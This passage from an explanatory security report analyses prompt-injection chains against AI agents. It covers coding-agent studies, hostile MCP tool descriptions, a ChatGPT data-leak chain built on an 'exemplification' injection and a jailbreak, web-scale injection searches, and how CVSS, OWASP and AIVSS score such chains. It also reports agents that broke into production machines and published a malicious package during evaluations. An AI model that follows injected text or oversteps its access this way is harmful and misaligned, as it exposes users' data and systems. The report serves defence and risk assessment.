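| Opening another user's transaction by its number | The tool didn't check who owned the transaction |
| Stealing a conversation | The web reader could send text to an attacker's site |

Unit 42 concludes that most of the weaknesses came from insecure design, bad configuration and unsafe tools, whichever framework the developer used. This suggests that changing frameworks would not solve the problem. In the first eight attacks, the attacker was also a user of the assistant. Only the conversation theft used indirect injection, through a website that the victim's assistant read. Unit 42 shows that the attacks worked but gives no success rates.

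The team goes too far when it also says that neither framework is inherently vulnerable. Both versions used the same tools, including a search tool and web reader from CrewAI, so the test could show that both frameworks passed hostile requests to those tools, but not that the tools themselves were safe. A year later, CERT/CC published CVEs for CrewAI's file and search tools and its unsafe fallback.

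Part of the disagreement is about whether this behaviour is a design choice or a bug. Unit 42 regarded a web reader with unlimited network access as the application developer's responsibility. CERT/CC treated very similar behaviour in CrewAI's search tools as a vulnerability in the product. Both views are reasonable, since a developer could have restricted network access but most would probably have accepted the framework's defaults.

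Unit 42 also notes that some attacks need no injection. In the transaction-number attack, the user asks for a transaction that belongs to someone else. The request contains no hidden instruction for a filter to detect, and the tool would return the record even if the model followed its instructions. Under the definition used here, this is an ordinary access-control flaw. It becomes part of an injection chain if a stranger's text makes another user's assistant request the record.

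### Coding agents

Coding agents read and edit a developer's files, run commands and often fetch web pages. A successful injection can therefore reach the developer's machine through these ordinary tools. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents. They read the source code where they could, reverse-engineered closed products and recorded the messages between the agents and their models. They withheld the agents' names while they were reporting the flaws.

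All eight agents had at least one route for indirect injection. The researchers ran arbitrary commands through five of them, and through four of those five they could also steal files from anywhere on the machine, even outside the project folder. The attacks started with web content and worked in the agents' default settings. The researchers counted an attack only if the user didn't have to do or approve anything else after giving the agent a task that led it to the hostile content.

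One data-theft chain started with a public issue on a code-hosting site. The agent could read private files outside the project, and a feature for drawing diagrams could load an external image. As in ForcedLeak, the request for the image carried the data out. The attack needed only two abilities that developers had given the agent, each safe enough on its own, and no component had to run hostile code.

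Lee and colleagues reported 15 security issues, excluding those that vendors dismissed as intended behaviour. Five concerned how agents interpreted commands, three concerned file access, and two let a model call tools that the user had turned off. The rest involved approval settings, a list of permitted commands and the diagram feature. About half of the issues look like programming mistakes, while the others come from permissions that were too broad.

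The study and a July 2026 demonstration by the AI Now Institute against Claude Code and Codex both indicate that a model can't reliably decide which of its own actions are safe enough to run without a person's approval. Infosecurity Magazine reported the demonstration in *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

The *Takedown* figures describe particular versions of the agents from 2025, which vendors may have changed since. They count the agents on which an attack was possible, so "five of eight" doesn't mean that an attack succeeds 62.5% of the time. The study is stronger evidence about how weaknesses combine than about the current safety of any product.

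### Malicious tool descriptions and packages

A model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, which the application adds to the model's prompt. Whoever runs an MCP server writes the descriptions of its tools. A malicious operator can put instructions in a description, and they enter the prompt even if the model never runs a search or opens a web page. Lee and colleagues found that all eight coding agents they examined added MCP descriptions to the prompt without alerting the user.

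The attacker must first persuade someone to connect the server, so this attack is harder than sending an email. But once the server is connected, the tool's description can affect every task in which the application includes it. The description can also contain instructions to use other tools. For example, a malicious weather tool might have no access to email, but its description could include an instruction to forward messages through a genuine mail tool.

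A hostile tool description can lose its influence during a long task. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to an ordinary search tool and a hostile tool disguised as a translator. The hostile tool's description contained an instruction to call it whenever garbled text appeared. They made garbled text appear at different points in a 20-round task and ran the test 20 times for each point. The smallest model didn't follow the instruction even in the early rounds. A larger one sometimes followed it in early rounds but soon almost never did.

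They then wrote the first few words of the model's reasoning, mentioning the garbled text. With this start, the smallest model called the hostile tool about 90% of the time or more, even in late rounds. The model could still follow the description, but had stopped connecting it with the garbled text. Zhou and colleagues used this finding to optimise triggers that prompted such reasoning automatically, and report that these kept working in seven longer scenarios.

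Rashidi's tests showed a similar decline for injections that arrived late in a task. Neither decline offers much protection against an attacker who can optimise the text. But the initial *SEAL* tests used Qwen-2.5, a 2024 model family, and counted an attack as successful once the agent called the hostile tool. To steal data, the attacker would also need the agent to send that tool something valuable.

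A malicious package can cause harm without influencing the model. Its code runs with whatever rights the application gives it, so it can read secrets or open a connection even if its description is accurate. If someone installs the package directly, that is an ordinary supply-chain problem, and it is part of an injection chain only if injected text makes the agent install or run it.

Lee and colleagues point out that training a model to separate instructions from data won't solve this problem, because a tool description is supposed to guide the model. A company can instead choose which servers employees may connect, keep a copy of each description it has reviewed and block later changes until someone reviews them. This would catch hostile instructions that an owner later adds to a harmless tool's description, but not harmful code that leaves the description unchanged.

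### Rein Security's claim about a retailer

In July 2026, the security vendor Rein Security claimed to have found a five-stage exploit chain in an unnamed major retailer's shopping assistant. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* summarises the company's report. The assistant's product-comparison feature could read outside websites, which let the researchers inject text. They then found that the search field had weaker filtering than the main chat, obtained details of the assistant's prompt and tools, and ran code in its backend environment. In the fifth stage, they found Google Maps access keys in the mobile app's traffic.

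The first four stages could form a chain, but the fifth doesn't seem to belong to it. The researchers found the keys by decrypting traffic from the app, which wouldn't require code execution on the retailer's server. Five may therefore be the number of findings rather than the number of dependent links.

Rein Security says it told the retailer about the flaws on March 13 and that they remained on July 16. Because the retailer is anonymous, outsiders can't verify the code execution, confirm that the flaws went unfixed or get the retailer's account. Rein Security used the case to argue that filters on a model's input and output can't detect what its tools do. The CrewAI and Unit 42 cases support that argument with more public detail.

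### Repairs for tools

Developers should use ordinary code to check the arguments a model writes before a tool uses them. For databases, parameterised queries are better than searching the text for suspicious characters. A file tool should resolve any shortcuts in the path, then check that the full path is inside the permitted folder.

Web addresses are harder to check because their destination can change. CrewAI's validate_url failed because the tool could connect to a different destination from the one the function had checked. A short list of permitted sites is safer than a long list of forbidden ones, but would make a general research agent much less useful. Operating-system commands are harder still to check, as the five command-interpretation issues in *Takedown* suggest. A tool that can only run a project's tests needs less checking than one that accepts any command.

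A request can pass even perfect validation without serving the user. For example, a valid email address may belong to the attacker, or a valid transaction number may belong to another customer. To address this weakness, the company has to reduce what the tool is allowed to do.

Suppose the order-lookup tool serves 10,000 customers through one database account. An injection could expose every customer's order history. If the tool instead receives a temporary credential for the logged-in customer, the database will return only that customer's orders. The application must take the customer's identity from the login session, because an injection could change an identity that the model supplies.

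User-level credentials would have stopped Unit 42's attacker from reading other users' transactions. They offer less protection against attacks like EchoLeak, which use the victim's own access. Credentials limited to the specific task would help more. An assistant answering a question about one late order needs to read that order, but it doesn't need to change it or read the previous ten years of purchases. Such credentials take work to design, and an open-ended assistant may not know in advance which records it needs.

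Giving an application fewer secrets also reduces the effect of undiscovered bugs. The LangChain flaw could reveal only secrets that the application's process held. If that process had no database password in its environment, the attacker couldn't get the password this way.

How much a sandbox limits hostile code depends on its settings. The interpreter that Unit 42 attacked ran in a container, but the container included a folder with credentials and could reach the metadata service. The researchers stole secrets through both without escaping the container. They recommend sharing only the folders a task needs, storing temporary files in memory and blocking risky system functions. CrewAI's fallback shows that a tool should also stop when its sandbox is unavailable. Stopping may interrupt a service, but it alerts the operator to the problem.

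Running the whole agent in a container would protect the rest of a developer's machine from a coding agent, but everything inside the container would still be at risk, and Lee and colleagues warn about the extra set-up and maintenance. In the Infosecurity Magazine report, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI argues for separating untrusted data, command execution and sensitive environments instead of combining them in one process. For example, an agent that reviews unfamiliar code could work in a container without passwords or company files, then return a written report. Another program could apply changes after a person has reviewed them. This is less convenient than letting one agent find and repair a problem, but an attacker who hijacked the reviewing agent would have much less to steal.

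Outbound network limits should operate outside the tool, for example in a firewall. A firewall can block a connection to an internal machine even when a faulty address check has approved it. Blocking the metadata service would have stopped Unit 42's token theft, and a list of permitted sites would have stopped the conversation theft. One coding agent in *Takedown* blocked all network calls, which also prevents legitimate downloads.

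These limits fail if an attacker can send data through a permitted service, as EchoLeak did with Microsoft Teams. They also don't help when the attacker is the user, as in most of Unit 42's attacks, because the assistant can put the stolen data in its reply. In that case, the protection has to prevent the tool from getting the data.

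## How reliably chains work and whether attackers use them

An attacker needs every link in a chain to work, so a chain can't succeed more often than its least reliable link. But a chain that usually fails may still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying.

### The probability of a whole chain

Let *L*₁ to *L*ₙ be the events that each link works. The probability of the whole chain is

P(chain) = P(*L*₁) × P(*L*₂ | *L*₁) × … × P(*L*ₙ | *L*₁, …, *L*ₙ₋₁)

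where the vertical bar means "given that". Each factor is the chance that a link works once all the earlier ones have worked.

Suppose an attacker plants a ticket in the support assistant's vector store, and a search has a 0.6 chance of retrieving it. If the search retrieves the ticket, the model has a 0.3 chance of complying with its instructions, and if the model complies, the tool call has a 0.9 chance of succeeding. The chain then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.162, or about one attempt in six.

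A tester should measure each step's success rate only in sessions where the earlier steps succeeded. If the search retrieves the ticket in 0.6 of sessions and the model complies in 0.3 of those, the model would comply in 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 of all sessions. Multiplying that 0.18 by 0.6 would count the retrieval step twice. Multiplying rates from different studies is also risky, because wording that ranks well in a search may be worse at influencing the model.

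If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.162)²⁰, or about 97%. A partial defence therefore helps less than its effect on one attempt suggests. A filter that halved the model's compliance would cut the chain's success rate to 8.1% per attempt, but the attacker would still have an 82% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. To keep that chance below 5%, the company would have to reduce the rate per attempt to about 0.26%. A rule in ordinary software that always blocks the tool call reduces the chance to zero for any number of attempts.

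Players of the Freysa game needed 482 attempts to persuade the agent to pay out. They used different wording, so these weren't repeats of one attack, but a success rate of about 0.2% was enough because they could keep trying.

### When repetition gains nothing

The 97% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. For example, one company's firewall may block the attacker's address every time, while another company has no firewall. In each of the following cases, the first attempt on a randomly chosen deployment succeeds 16.2% of the time, but repeating the attack helps by very different amounts.

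| Where the attack works | Success in one attempt | Success in 20 attempts on the same deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On every deployment, 16.2% of the time | 16.2% | 97% |
| On half of deployments, 32.4% of the time | 16.2% | 50% |
| On 16.2% of deployments, every time | 16.2% | 16.2% |

Most real chains probably fall between the extremes. Some failures are due to chance, because models can respond differently to the same text and users ask different questions, but repeating an attack won't get it past a missing permission or a blocked address.

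An attacker who doesn't care which company they attack can get around fixed obstacles by trying many companies. With one attempt at each of 20 unrelated deployments, the chance of at least one success is again about 97%, even if the attack would always work on some deployments and never on others. That calculation doesn't hold if all 20 companies use the same hosted product, because one fix by the vendor could stop every attempt.

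A published success rate of 16% is consistent with every row of the table. To tell which row applies, researchers would have to repeat the same attack on several deployments and report each deployment's results separately.

### The privacy-leakage study

Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, tested a chain against ChatGPT as outsiders, without access to the model's weights or its developer's instructions. The victim asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page that the attacker wrote. The chain has four steps:

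1. The page contains text that the victim's browser hides or makes hard to notice, but that ChatGPT still reads.
2. The text diverts ChatGPT from the summary to the attacker's task.
3. ChatGPT opens another page, whose text is a jailbreak intended to overcome the model's refusal to leak personal information.
4. ChatGPT requests a web address that contains a personal detail from its memory, and the attacker's server records the request.

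The researchers measured success rates only for the second step, comparing two techniques. Fake completion, which Willison described in 2022, makes it look as if the model has already finished the user's task. Their own technique, exemplification, presents the user's request and the harmless start of the page as a worked example, so the attacker's task looks like the one to do next.

| Part of the chain | System | Result |
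|---|---|---|
| Hiding the text from the victim | Chrome | No success rate |
| Injection by fake completion | ChatGPT 5.3 | 4 of 136 attempts (3%) |
| Injection by exemplification | ChatGPT 5.3 | 121 of 168 attempts (72%) |
| Jailbreak | ChatGPT 5.2 | No separate success rate |
| Whole chain | ChatGPT 5.2 | Worked in a demonstration, with no success rate |

In the demonstration, the researchers' server logged three requests from ChatGPT within five seconds. ChatGPT fetched the original page, then the jailbreak page, and then an address containing a fictitious user's birthday. This shows that the chain can work in a deployed product, but one success is almost no evidence of how often it does.

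The 72% is therefore not the success rate of the whole chain. With a 72% injection rate, and if every later step always worked, the chain would succeed 36% of the time if the jailbreak worked half the time, and about 7% of the time if it worked one time in ten. These figures also assume that the injection works equally well on both versions of ChatGPT, which the researchers didn't test. They acknowledge that the jailbreak's success rate affects the whole chain.

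An injection that fails the first time could succeed when repeated. The researchers reused the same basic request and changed only part of the web address, to prevent ChatGPT from reading a saved copy of the page. Exemplification sometimes worked and sometimes failed under these nearly identical conditions.

Yang and colleagues' 168 attempts were too similar to show how well the attack would work with other requests. They wrote the page for a request they already knew, but a real attacker would have to guess it. They ran the tests in Korean and noticed that small changes in tone affected the results. A real attacker would also need someone to find the page and ask ChatGPT to read it, and that person's ChatGPT memory would have to contain something worth stealing. Each of these requirements lowers the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

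### Compliance rates and completed chains

A test based only on fake completion would have made ChatGPT 5.3 look fairly safe. The gap between 3% and 72% fits Ye and colleagues' conclusion that models detect familiar attacks but don't reliably identify where text came from. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of old attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety against an attacker who can invent a new one.

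Benchmarks also use different definitions of success, so their figures are not interchangeable. Yang and colleagues' 72% measures whether the model carried out an injected task. Rashidi counted hostile requests to simulated tools, and *Takedown* counted coding agents on which a complete chain worked.

Yang and colleagues cite the InjecAgent and AgentDojo benchmarks as evidence that injection still works against agents with tools. Both date from 2024, so their original results don't describe current models. The 72% figure is also partly out of date, because OpenAI has released newer models than ChatGPT 5.3. Exemplification may work less well on them, or an attacker may have found a better technique.

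### Injections on the public web

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages each month, for evidence of real attackers. Its researchers first looked for phrases common in known injections. Most of the initial matches came from harmless material, such as research papers and security articles about prompt injection, so the researchers used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page. People then checked the results.

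Many of the remaining injections were pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some website owners used injections to seek better summaries of their pages, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. Many sites told AI agents not to crawl them, and one tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading.

Google found a small number of injections meant to steal data and several meant to delete files from the user's machine. It considered its file-deletion example unlikely to work, and most of the people who wrote these injections seemed to be experimenting or joking. Google didn't find significant use of the advanced data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

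Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be eight pages or 8,000. The archive's size also varies from month to month, and Google doesn't say whether it corrected for this. The rise is a reason to repeat the search, but three months is too short to establish a long-term trend.

The search method may also partly explain why the attacks looked crude. Google searched for well-known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. It might have missed a web page that seemed to address a human reader, as EchoLeak's email did. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and can't include private emails or support tickets, which an attacker can use to target a particular company.

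Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of such pages in the same week. Two companies finding hostile text makes it more likely that the activity is real, but doesn't establish that any agent followed the instructions.

### From planted text to confirmed losses

Planted text does harm only if an agent reads it and the later steps in the chain work, so evidence of planted text or an attempted attack does not by itself show that any loss occurred.

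| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text on a public page | Someone wrote instructions for AI systems | Whether any agent read them |
| A criminal tool for injection | Someone is preparing attacks or hopes to sell the means | Whether anyone used it successfully |
| A log of an agent reading hostile text | An attempt reached a target | Whether the model complied and the later links worked |
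| An investigation that traces stolen data or money to injected text | A completed attack caused a loss | How common such losses are |

Google's search belongs in the first row. In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing indirect injection tools to target AI agents. This is stronger evidence of criminal intent than a prank on a website, but it doesn't show that criminals have used the tools to rob anyone.

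Confirmed losses are much rarer among the cases described so far. Noma Security reported no theft from real Salesforce customers, and Microsoft said EchoLeak affected none of its customers. The Freysa payout involved real money, but it was part of a game that invited people to try to win it.

OWASP's regular incident reviews include attacks carried out with AI, which are different from attacks that inject text into a victim's assistant. Its review for January 1 to April 11, 2026, isn't meant to be exhaustive. According to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, one of the most significant cases in it was a breach of Mexican government agencies that exposed about 150 GB of data. The attackers used tools such as Claude and ChatGPT to automate their search for targets and help develop exploits.

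Readers also can't calculate an attack rate from the reviews, because editors choose which cases to include. OWASP (2025) said an earlier edition mixed documented exploits with vulnerability research, so counting every entry as a criminal attack would overstate the danger. The list may also be incomplete.

SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises the review for July to September 2026, which highlighted three incidents:

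- OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation and ran code on 41 of its production machines.
- Two waves of self-spreading malware infected software packages. The malware took advantage of configuration files for coding assistants, among other things.
- An Anthropic agent published a malicious software package during an evaluation. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

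SC Media doesn't describe any of these incidents as starting with text injected by an attacker. The Anthropic agent acted after reading setup instructions that named a nonexistent package. Those instructions influenced the agent, but that alone doesn't make them an attack. The incidents are good evidence that agents with broad access can do serious damage, but weaker evidence that attackers are using injection to cause it.

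### Why OWASP ranks prompt injection first

OWASP also publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection ranks first in the current edition, released in August 2026, as it did in the previous one (OWASP, 2026). However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone.

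The ranking method explains how both can be true. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), a vote among practitioners counted for 75% of the ranking and incident data for 25%. Earlier editions relied entirely on the vote. The project leads limited the data's weight because they didn't want one unusual year to outweigh practitioners' judgment.

Suppose both inputs are scores out of 10. Prompt injection gets 9 from the voters and 1 from the incident data, while another risk gets 6 and 9. The combined scores are:

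- Prompt injection: 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.0
- The other risk: 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 9 = 6.75

These scores are invented, but the weights are OWASP's. When the vote and the incident data are scored on the same scale, a risk ranks above another if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the incident data. First place therefore mostly reflects what practitioners worry about.

The incident data came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. According to Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, quoted by ReversingLabs, the team collected 7,714 records and used automated classifiers to sort the 6,639 that contained enough detail. These records include flaws that researchers reported before anyone exploited them, so 6,639 isn't a count of successful attacks.

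SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the full order:

| Rank | Risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure |
| 3 | Excessive agency |
| 4 | Supply chain risks |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption |
| 7 | Misinformation |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| 10 | Improper output handling |

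A retrieval store can be an important part of a chain even though vector and embedding weaknesses rank only ninth. An attack like EchoLeak could count as prompt injection, information disclosure or improper output handling, as well as a retrieval problem. A list of separate risks has no obvious place for damage caused by several of them combined.

Excessive agency, or giving an AI system too much power to act, rose from sixth to third in the ranking. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said in an OWASP announcement (2026) that expert judgment and the incident record agreed most clearly on this risk. Zenity sponsors the project and has a commercial interest in agent security, but Help Net Security also reports that the vote and the data both pushed the risk up. Readers who distrust a ranking based mainly on opinion may find better support for excessive agency's third place than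 for the top risk's first place.

### Under-reporting or exaggeration

OWASP attributes the low incident count to a "defense effect". Security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so few successful attacks reach public databases, and the count understates the risk.

This explanation is plausible but hard to test from the count alone, because the same argument could justify a high ranking for any risk with few incidents. Better evidence would be records of blocked attacks, or more losses at companies with weak defences. It is also hard to reconcile the explanation with the project leads' advice to assume that the model will be fooled. If models are easy to fool, the low count must come from good limits on what applications can do, a lack of serious attackers or poor records.

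Poor records could hide many successful attacks. An attack enters the count only if someone notices it, publishes it and classifies it as prompt injection. Suppose victims notice 20% of 1,000 successful attacks, a quarter of those become public, and the classifier labels half of the public ones as prompt injection. The count would be 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 25, the same as if only 25 attacks had succeeded and all had been recorded correctly.

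Cases are likely to be lost at each of these stages. EchoLeak's email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and ZombieAgent's requests came from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's company couldn't see them. OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report about false memories as a model safety issue, so a real flaw can be left out of security databases. A classifier might also file a chain under the bug that ran the attacker's code instead of the prompt injection used to reach that bug.

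The list may leave out more cases because of its scope, since the project leads say that once a model has tools and memory, its risks belong in OWASP's separate list for agents. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that OWASP connects prompt injection to six of the ten risks on that list. A category can include many incidents that involve no injection, so this count doesn't mean that injection plays a part in 60% of incidents, and it doesn't establish the headline's claim.

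In March 2026, attackers put a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use. People downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in three hours. The operator of postmark-mcp, a malicious MCP package, released 15 harmless versions before adding code to steal data. Both were real attacks on the software around agents, but a malicious package can work without prompt injection.

They also support the view that people overstate the danger of injection. An attacker who can poison a popular package doesn't need to guess which question will retrieve an email or whether a model will comply. Google writes that attackers used to consider indirect injection difficult and that hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. Many of the best-known injection chains were published by companies that sell security products and so have a reason to publicise worst cases, though fixes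 from the affected products' vendors confirm that several of the flaws were real.

Small thefts are probably the most under-reported. A victim may not notice a leaked email address, but a company is likely to notice missing money or a disabled server. It is therefore reasonable to think that the public count is too low without assuming that many disasters went unreported. There is much stronger evidence that attackers are experimenting and criminals are preparing than that losses are widespread.

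Past numbers are also a poor guide to future attacks. Google expects more frequent and more sophisticated attacks because agents now have more valuable access and attackers can use AI to automate their work. AI vendors could test that forecast by publishing how often their products read hostile text, how often the model complies and how often a harmful tool call goes through.

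## How the severity of a chain is scored

Vendors and security teams use severity scores to decide which flaws to fix first. CVSS, the usual system, rates individual flaws, so a chain can get a misleading score or none at all. Newer methods are meant to account for an agent's capabilities or the whole path of an attack, but they also have problems.

### What a CVSS score measures

CVSS version 3.1 has three groups of metrics, described in FIRST's *User Guide* (2019). Base metrics cover the properties of a flaw that stay the same over time and in every installation. Temporal metrics cover properties that change over time, such as whether a working exploit exists, and environmental metrics describe one company's systems. The scores in this section are base scores unless the text says otherwise.

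FIRST warns that a base score measures severity and that people should not assess risk from it alone. But cut-off scores encourage them to do so. FIRST's guide gives the example of the payment card industry's security standard, which required merchants to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more.

The base score has two parts. Exploitability depends on where the attacker must be (attack vector), on conditions outside the attacker's control (attack complexity), on the access the attacker already needs (privileges required) and on whether another person must do something (user interaction). Impact depends on the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. FIRST's specification gives each rating a number and combines them as follows:

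exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

*C*, *I* and *A* are 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high loss. The score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to the next tenth and limited to 10. A different formula applies when the damage crosses a security boundary.

Analysts should count only the impact they are confident an attacker can achieve. In one of FIRST's examples, a remote attacker gets a web server to reveal the administrator's password. The flaw scores 7.5, for confidentiality alone, because nobody knows whether the attacker can reach a login prompt. If a local user gets the same password from the operating system, the flaw scores 7.8, because that user can log in with it. By the same reasoning, an injection should get a low score if nobody has shown that it can reach a dangerous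 tool.

### FIRST's guidance on chains

FIRST has no formal metric for chains, but its guide allows an analyst to publish a combined score alongside the scores of the separate flaws. The analyst combines the least restrictive exploitability ratings with the most severe impact ratings.

FIRST illustrates this with two flaws. Flaw B lets a remote attacker run code with limited effects after a user takes some action, and flaw A lets a local user take full control. Exploiting B gives the attacker the local access that A requires, so the chain has B's exploitability and A's impact. B scores 6.3, A scores 7.8 and the chain scores 8.8.

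That doesn't always happen. Suppose the support assistant's report script has a flaw that lets anyone with an ordinary account on the company's machine take full control of that machine. Customers don't have an account there, but the assistant runs the script under one, so an injection in a ticket could make the assistant supply the input that exploits the flaw.

By itself, the injection has a low impact on integrity because it changes only the assistant's output. Its complexity is high because a search must return the ticket and the model must follow the injected instructions. It also needs user interaction because an employee has to ask a related question.

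| Metric | Injection | Tool flaw | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network (0.85) | Local (0.55) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | High (0.44) | Low (0.77) | High (0.44) |
| Privileges required | None (0.85) | Low (0.62) | None (0.85) |
| User interaction | Required (0.62) | None (0.85) | Required (0.62) |
| Exploitability | 1.62 | 1.83 | 1.62 |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | None, low, none | High, high, high | High, high, high |
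| Impact | 1.41 | 5.87 | 5.87 |
| Score | 3.1 | 7.8 | 7.5 |

The chain scores 0.3 less than the tool flaw alone, although far more people can attempt it. Only someone with an account on the machine could use the tool flaw directly, but anyone who can open a ticket could try the chain. In the formula, remote access without privileges more than doubles the exploitability, but high complexity and user interaction then cut it by more than half.

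The 7.5 should therefore not replace the 7.8, especially since a local user can still exploit the tool flaw without any injection. FIRST advises publishing both scores. It also suggests naming the kinds of flaw that attackers often combine with the one being scored. An advisory about the report script could warn that prompt injection might let attackers reach the flaw from outside, even if nobody has demonstrated this yet.

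FIRST's wording leaves some doubt about the correct combined score, but using the exploitability of the attacker's first step, which gives 7.5, best fits its explanation. Choosing the least restrictive value for each metric separately would combine the injection's network access with the tool flaw's low complexity and lack of user interaction, giving 9.8. This contradicts FIRST's example, in which the chain keeps B's need for user interaction. Taking the exploitability values together from the more exploitable flaw, the tool flaw, would give 7.8, but that score describes an attacker who is already on the machine and doesn't need the injection.

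The complexity rating makes a larger difference. Changing it from high to low raises the injection's score from 3.1 to 4.3 and the chain's from 7.5 to 8.8. The injection alone would then exceed the payment card industry's cut-off. An analyst could reasonably choose "low" if the attacker can keep trying. CVSS has no metric for success rate, so the analyst has to convert a probability into either "low" or "high".

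Analysts may also disagree about the attack vector. FIRST tells them to rate a flaw as local if the user has to receive a malicious file that could equally have arrived on a USB drive. An injection in a document that a coding agent reads on a developer's machine might therefore count as local, even if the document came by email. A local rating would lower the example chain's score to 7.0.

The method also needs a rating for every flaw it combines. Two of the flaws in the ForcedLeak chain were a lapsed domain and an agent with few limits on what it would look up. Neither is a conventional software bug, so an analyst may find no published score for either.

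### Why scorers disagreed about a LangChain flaw

GitHub scored CVE-2025-68664, the LangChain flaw that could expose an application's secrets, at 9.3, which is critical. NIST, the US agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, gave it 8.2, which is high. A company that repairs critical flaws first could therefore give it a different priority depending on which score it imports.

CVSS 3.1 includes a metric called Scope, which is rated as changed when a flaw in a component under one security authority affects resources under another. This rating alone can raise a score from 8.2 to 9.3, as it does for a remote flaw that has low attack complexity, needs no privileges or user interaction, and has a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity.

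FIRST's examples don't settle which rating suits a stolen secret. Scope changes when a flaw in a web application affects users' browsers, or when an attacker escapes from a virtual machine. It usually doesn't change in an SQL injection if the application and its database share credentials. One analyst could argue that LangChain's flaw exposes secrets held by the same application, so nothing crosses a boundary. Another could point out that those secrets may open separate services. FIRST's password example favours the first view, because analysts who follow it don't count what an attacker might later do with a stolen password unless they know the attacker can use it.

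Applications built on language models will probably produce many such disagreements. A single agent may use a company's database, an outside mail service and a program on the user's machine, so analysts must consider several boundaries.

### Separate impact ratings in CVSS 4.0

CVSS version 4.0 replaces Scope with two sets of impact ratings, each covering confidentiality, integrity and availability. One set is for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and the other is for subsequent systems, which are any others harmed as a result. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) has separate sections on chaining and on the systems an attack affects.

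Suppose an injection makes the support assistant email other customers' orders to an attacker. The impact on the assistant's integrity might be low, because it still works and sent only one wrong message. If the orders are in a separate system, the confidentiality impact there could be high. Version 3.1 would combine these effects into one set of ratings, but version 4.0 rates the impact on each system separately.

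An analyst still has to decide where one system ends and the next begins. The ratings also don't show how many flaws an attack used. A rating of high impact on a subsequent system could result from one injection and a permitted database query, or from one injection and three other bugs.

Version 4.0 also bases its scores on experts' comparisons of groups of ratings instead of on the formula above, so an analyst can't add one flaw's exploitability to another's impact, as in the table. The analyst has to choose ratings for the whole chain and then enter them in the version 4.0 calculator.

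### How AIVSS adds an agent's capabilities

OWASP released version 0.8 of AIVSS on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It was still the current version in July, when Westcott (2026) reviewed it for the security company Spektion in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*.

OWASP argues that an agent's ability to plan, use tools and remember can make an ordinary flaw worse. An SQL injection bug in a reporting tool might expose a database. In an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and send email, the same bug could also deliver the data to a competitor. AIVSS starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift for these capabilities:

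uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1. The table gives the condition for a rating of 1 on each factor, along with OWASP's ratings for an example. In the example, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually change the goal of a long-running assistant, which then gives inaccurate results without triggering an alarm.

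| Factor | Condition for a rating of 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent acts in production or critical systems without a person's approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | It has broad, powerful tools | 0 |
| Language | Natural-language prompts directly control its plans and tools | 1 |
| Context | Broad information about its surroundings drives its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Its behaviour varies widely, with weak safeguards | 1 |
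| Opacity | Reviewers can't trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Its memory lasts across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | It can take on different roles or cross tenant boundaries | 0 |
| Multi-agent | It takes part in complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | It can change its tools or control flow, or generate and run code | 1 |

The ratings add up to 6.5. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated it and 0.50 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

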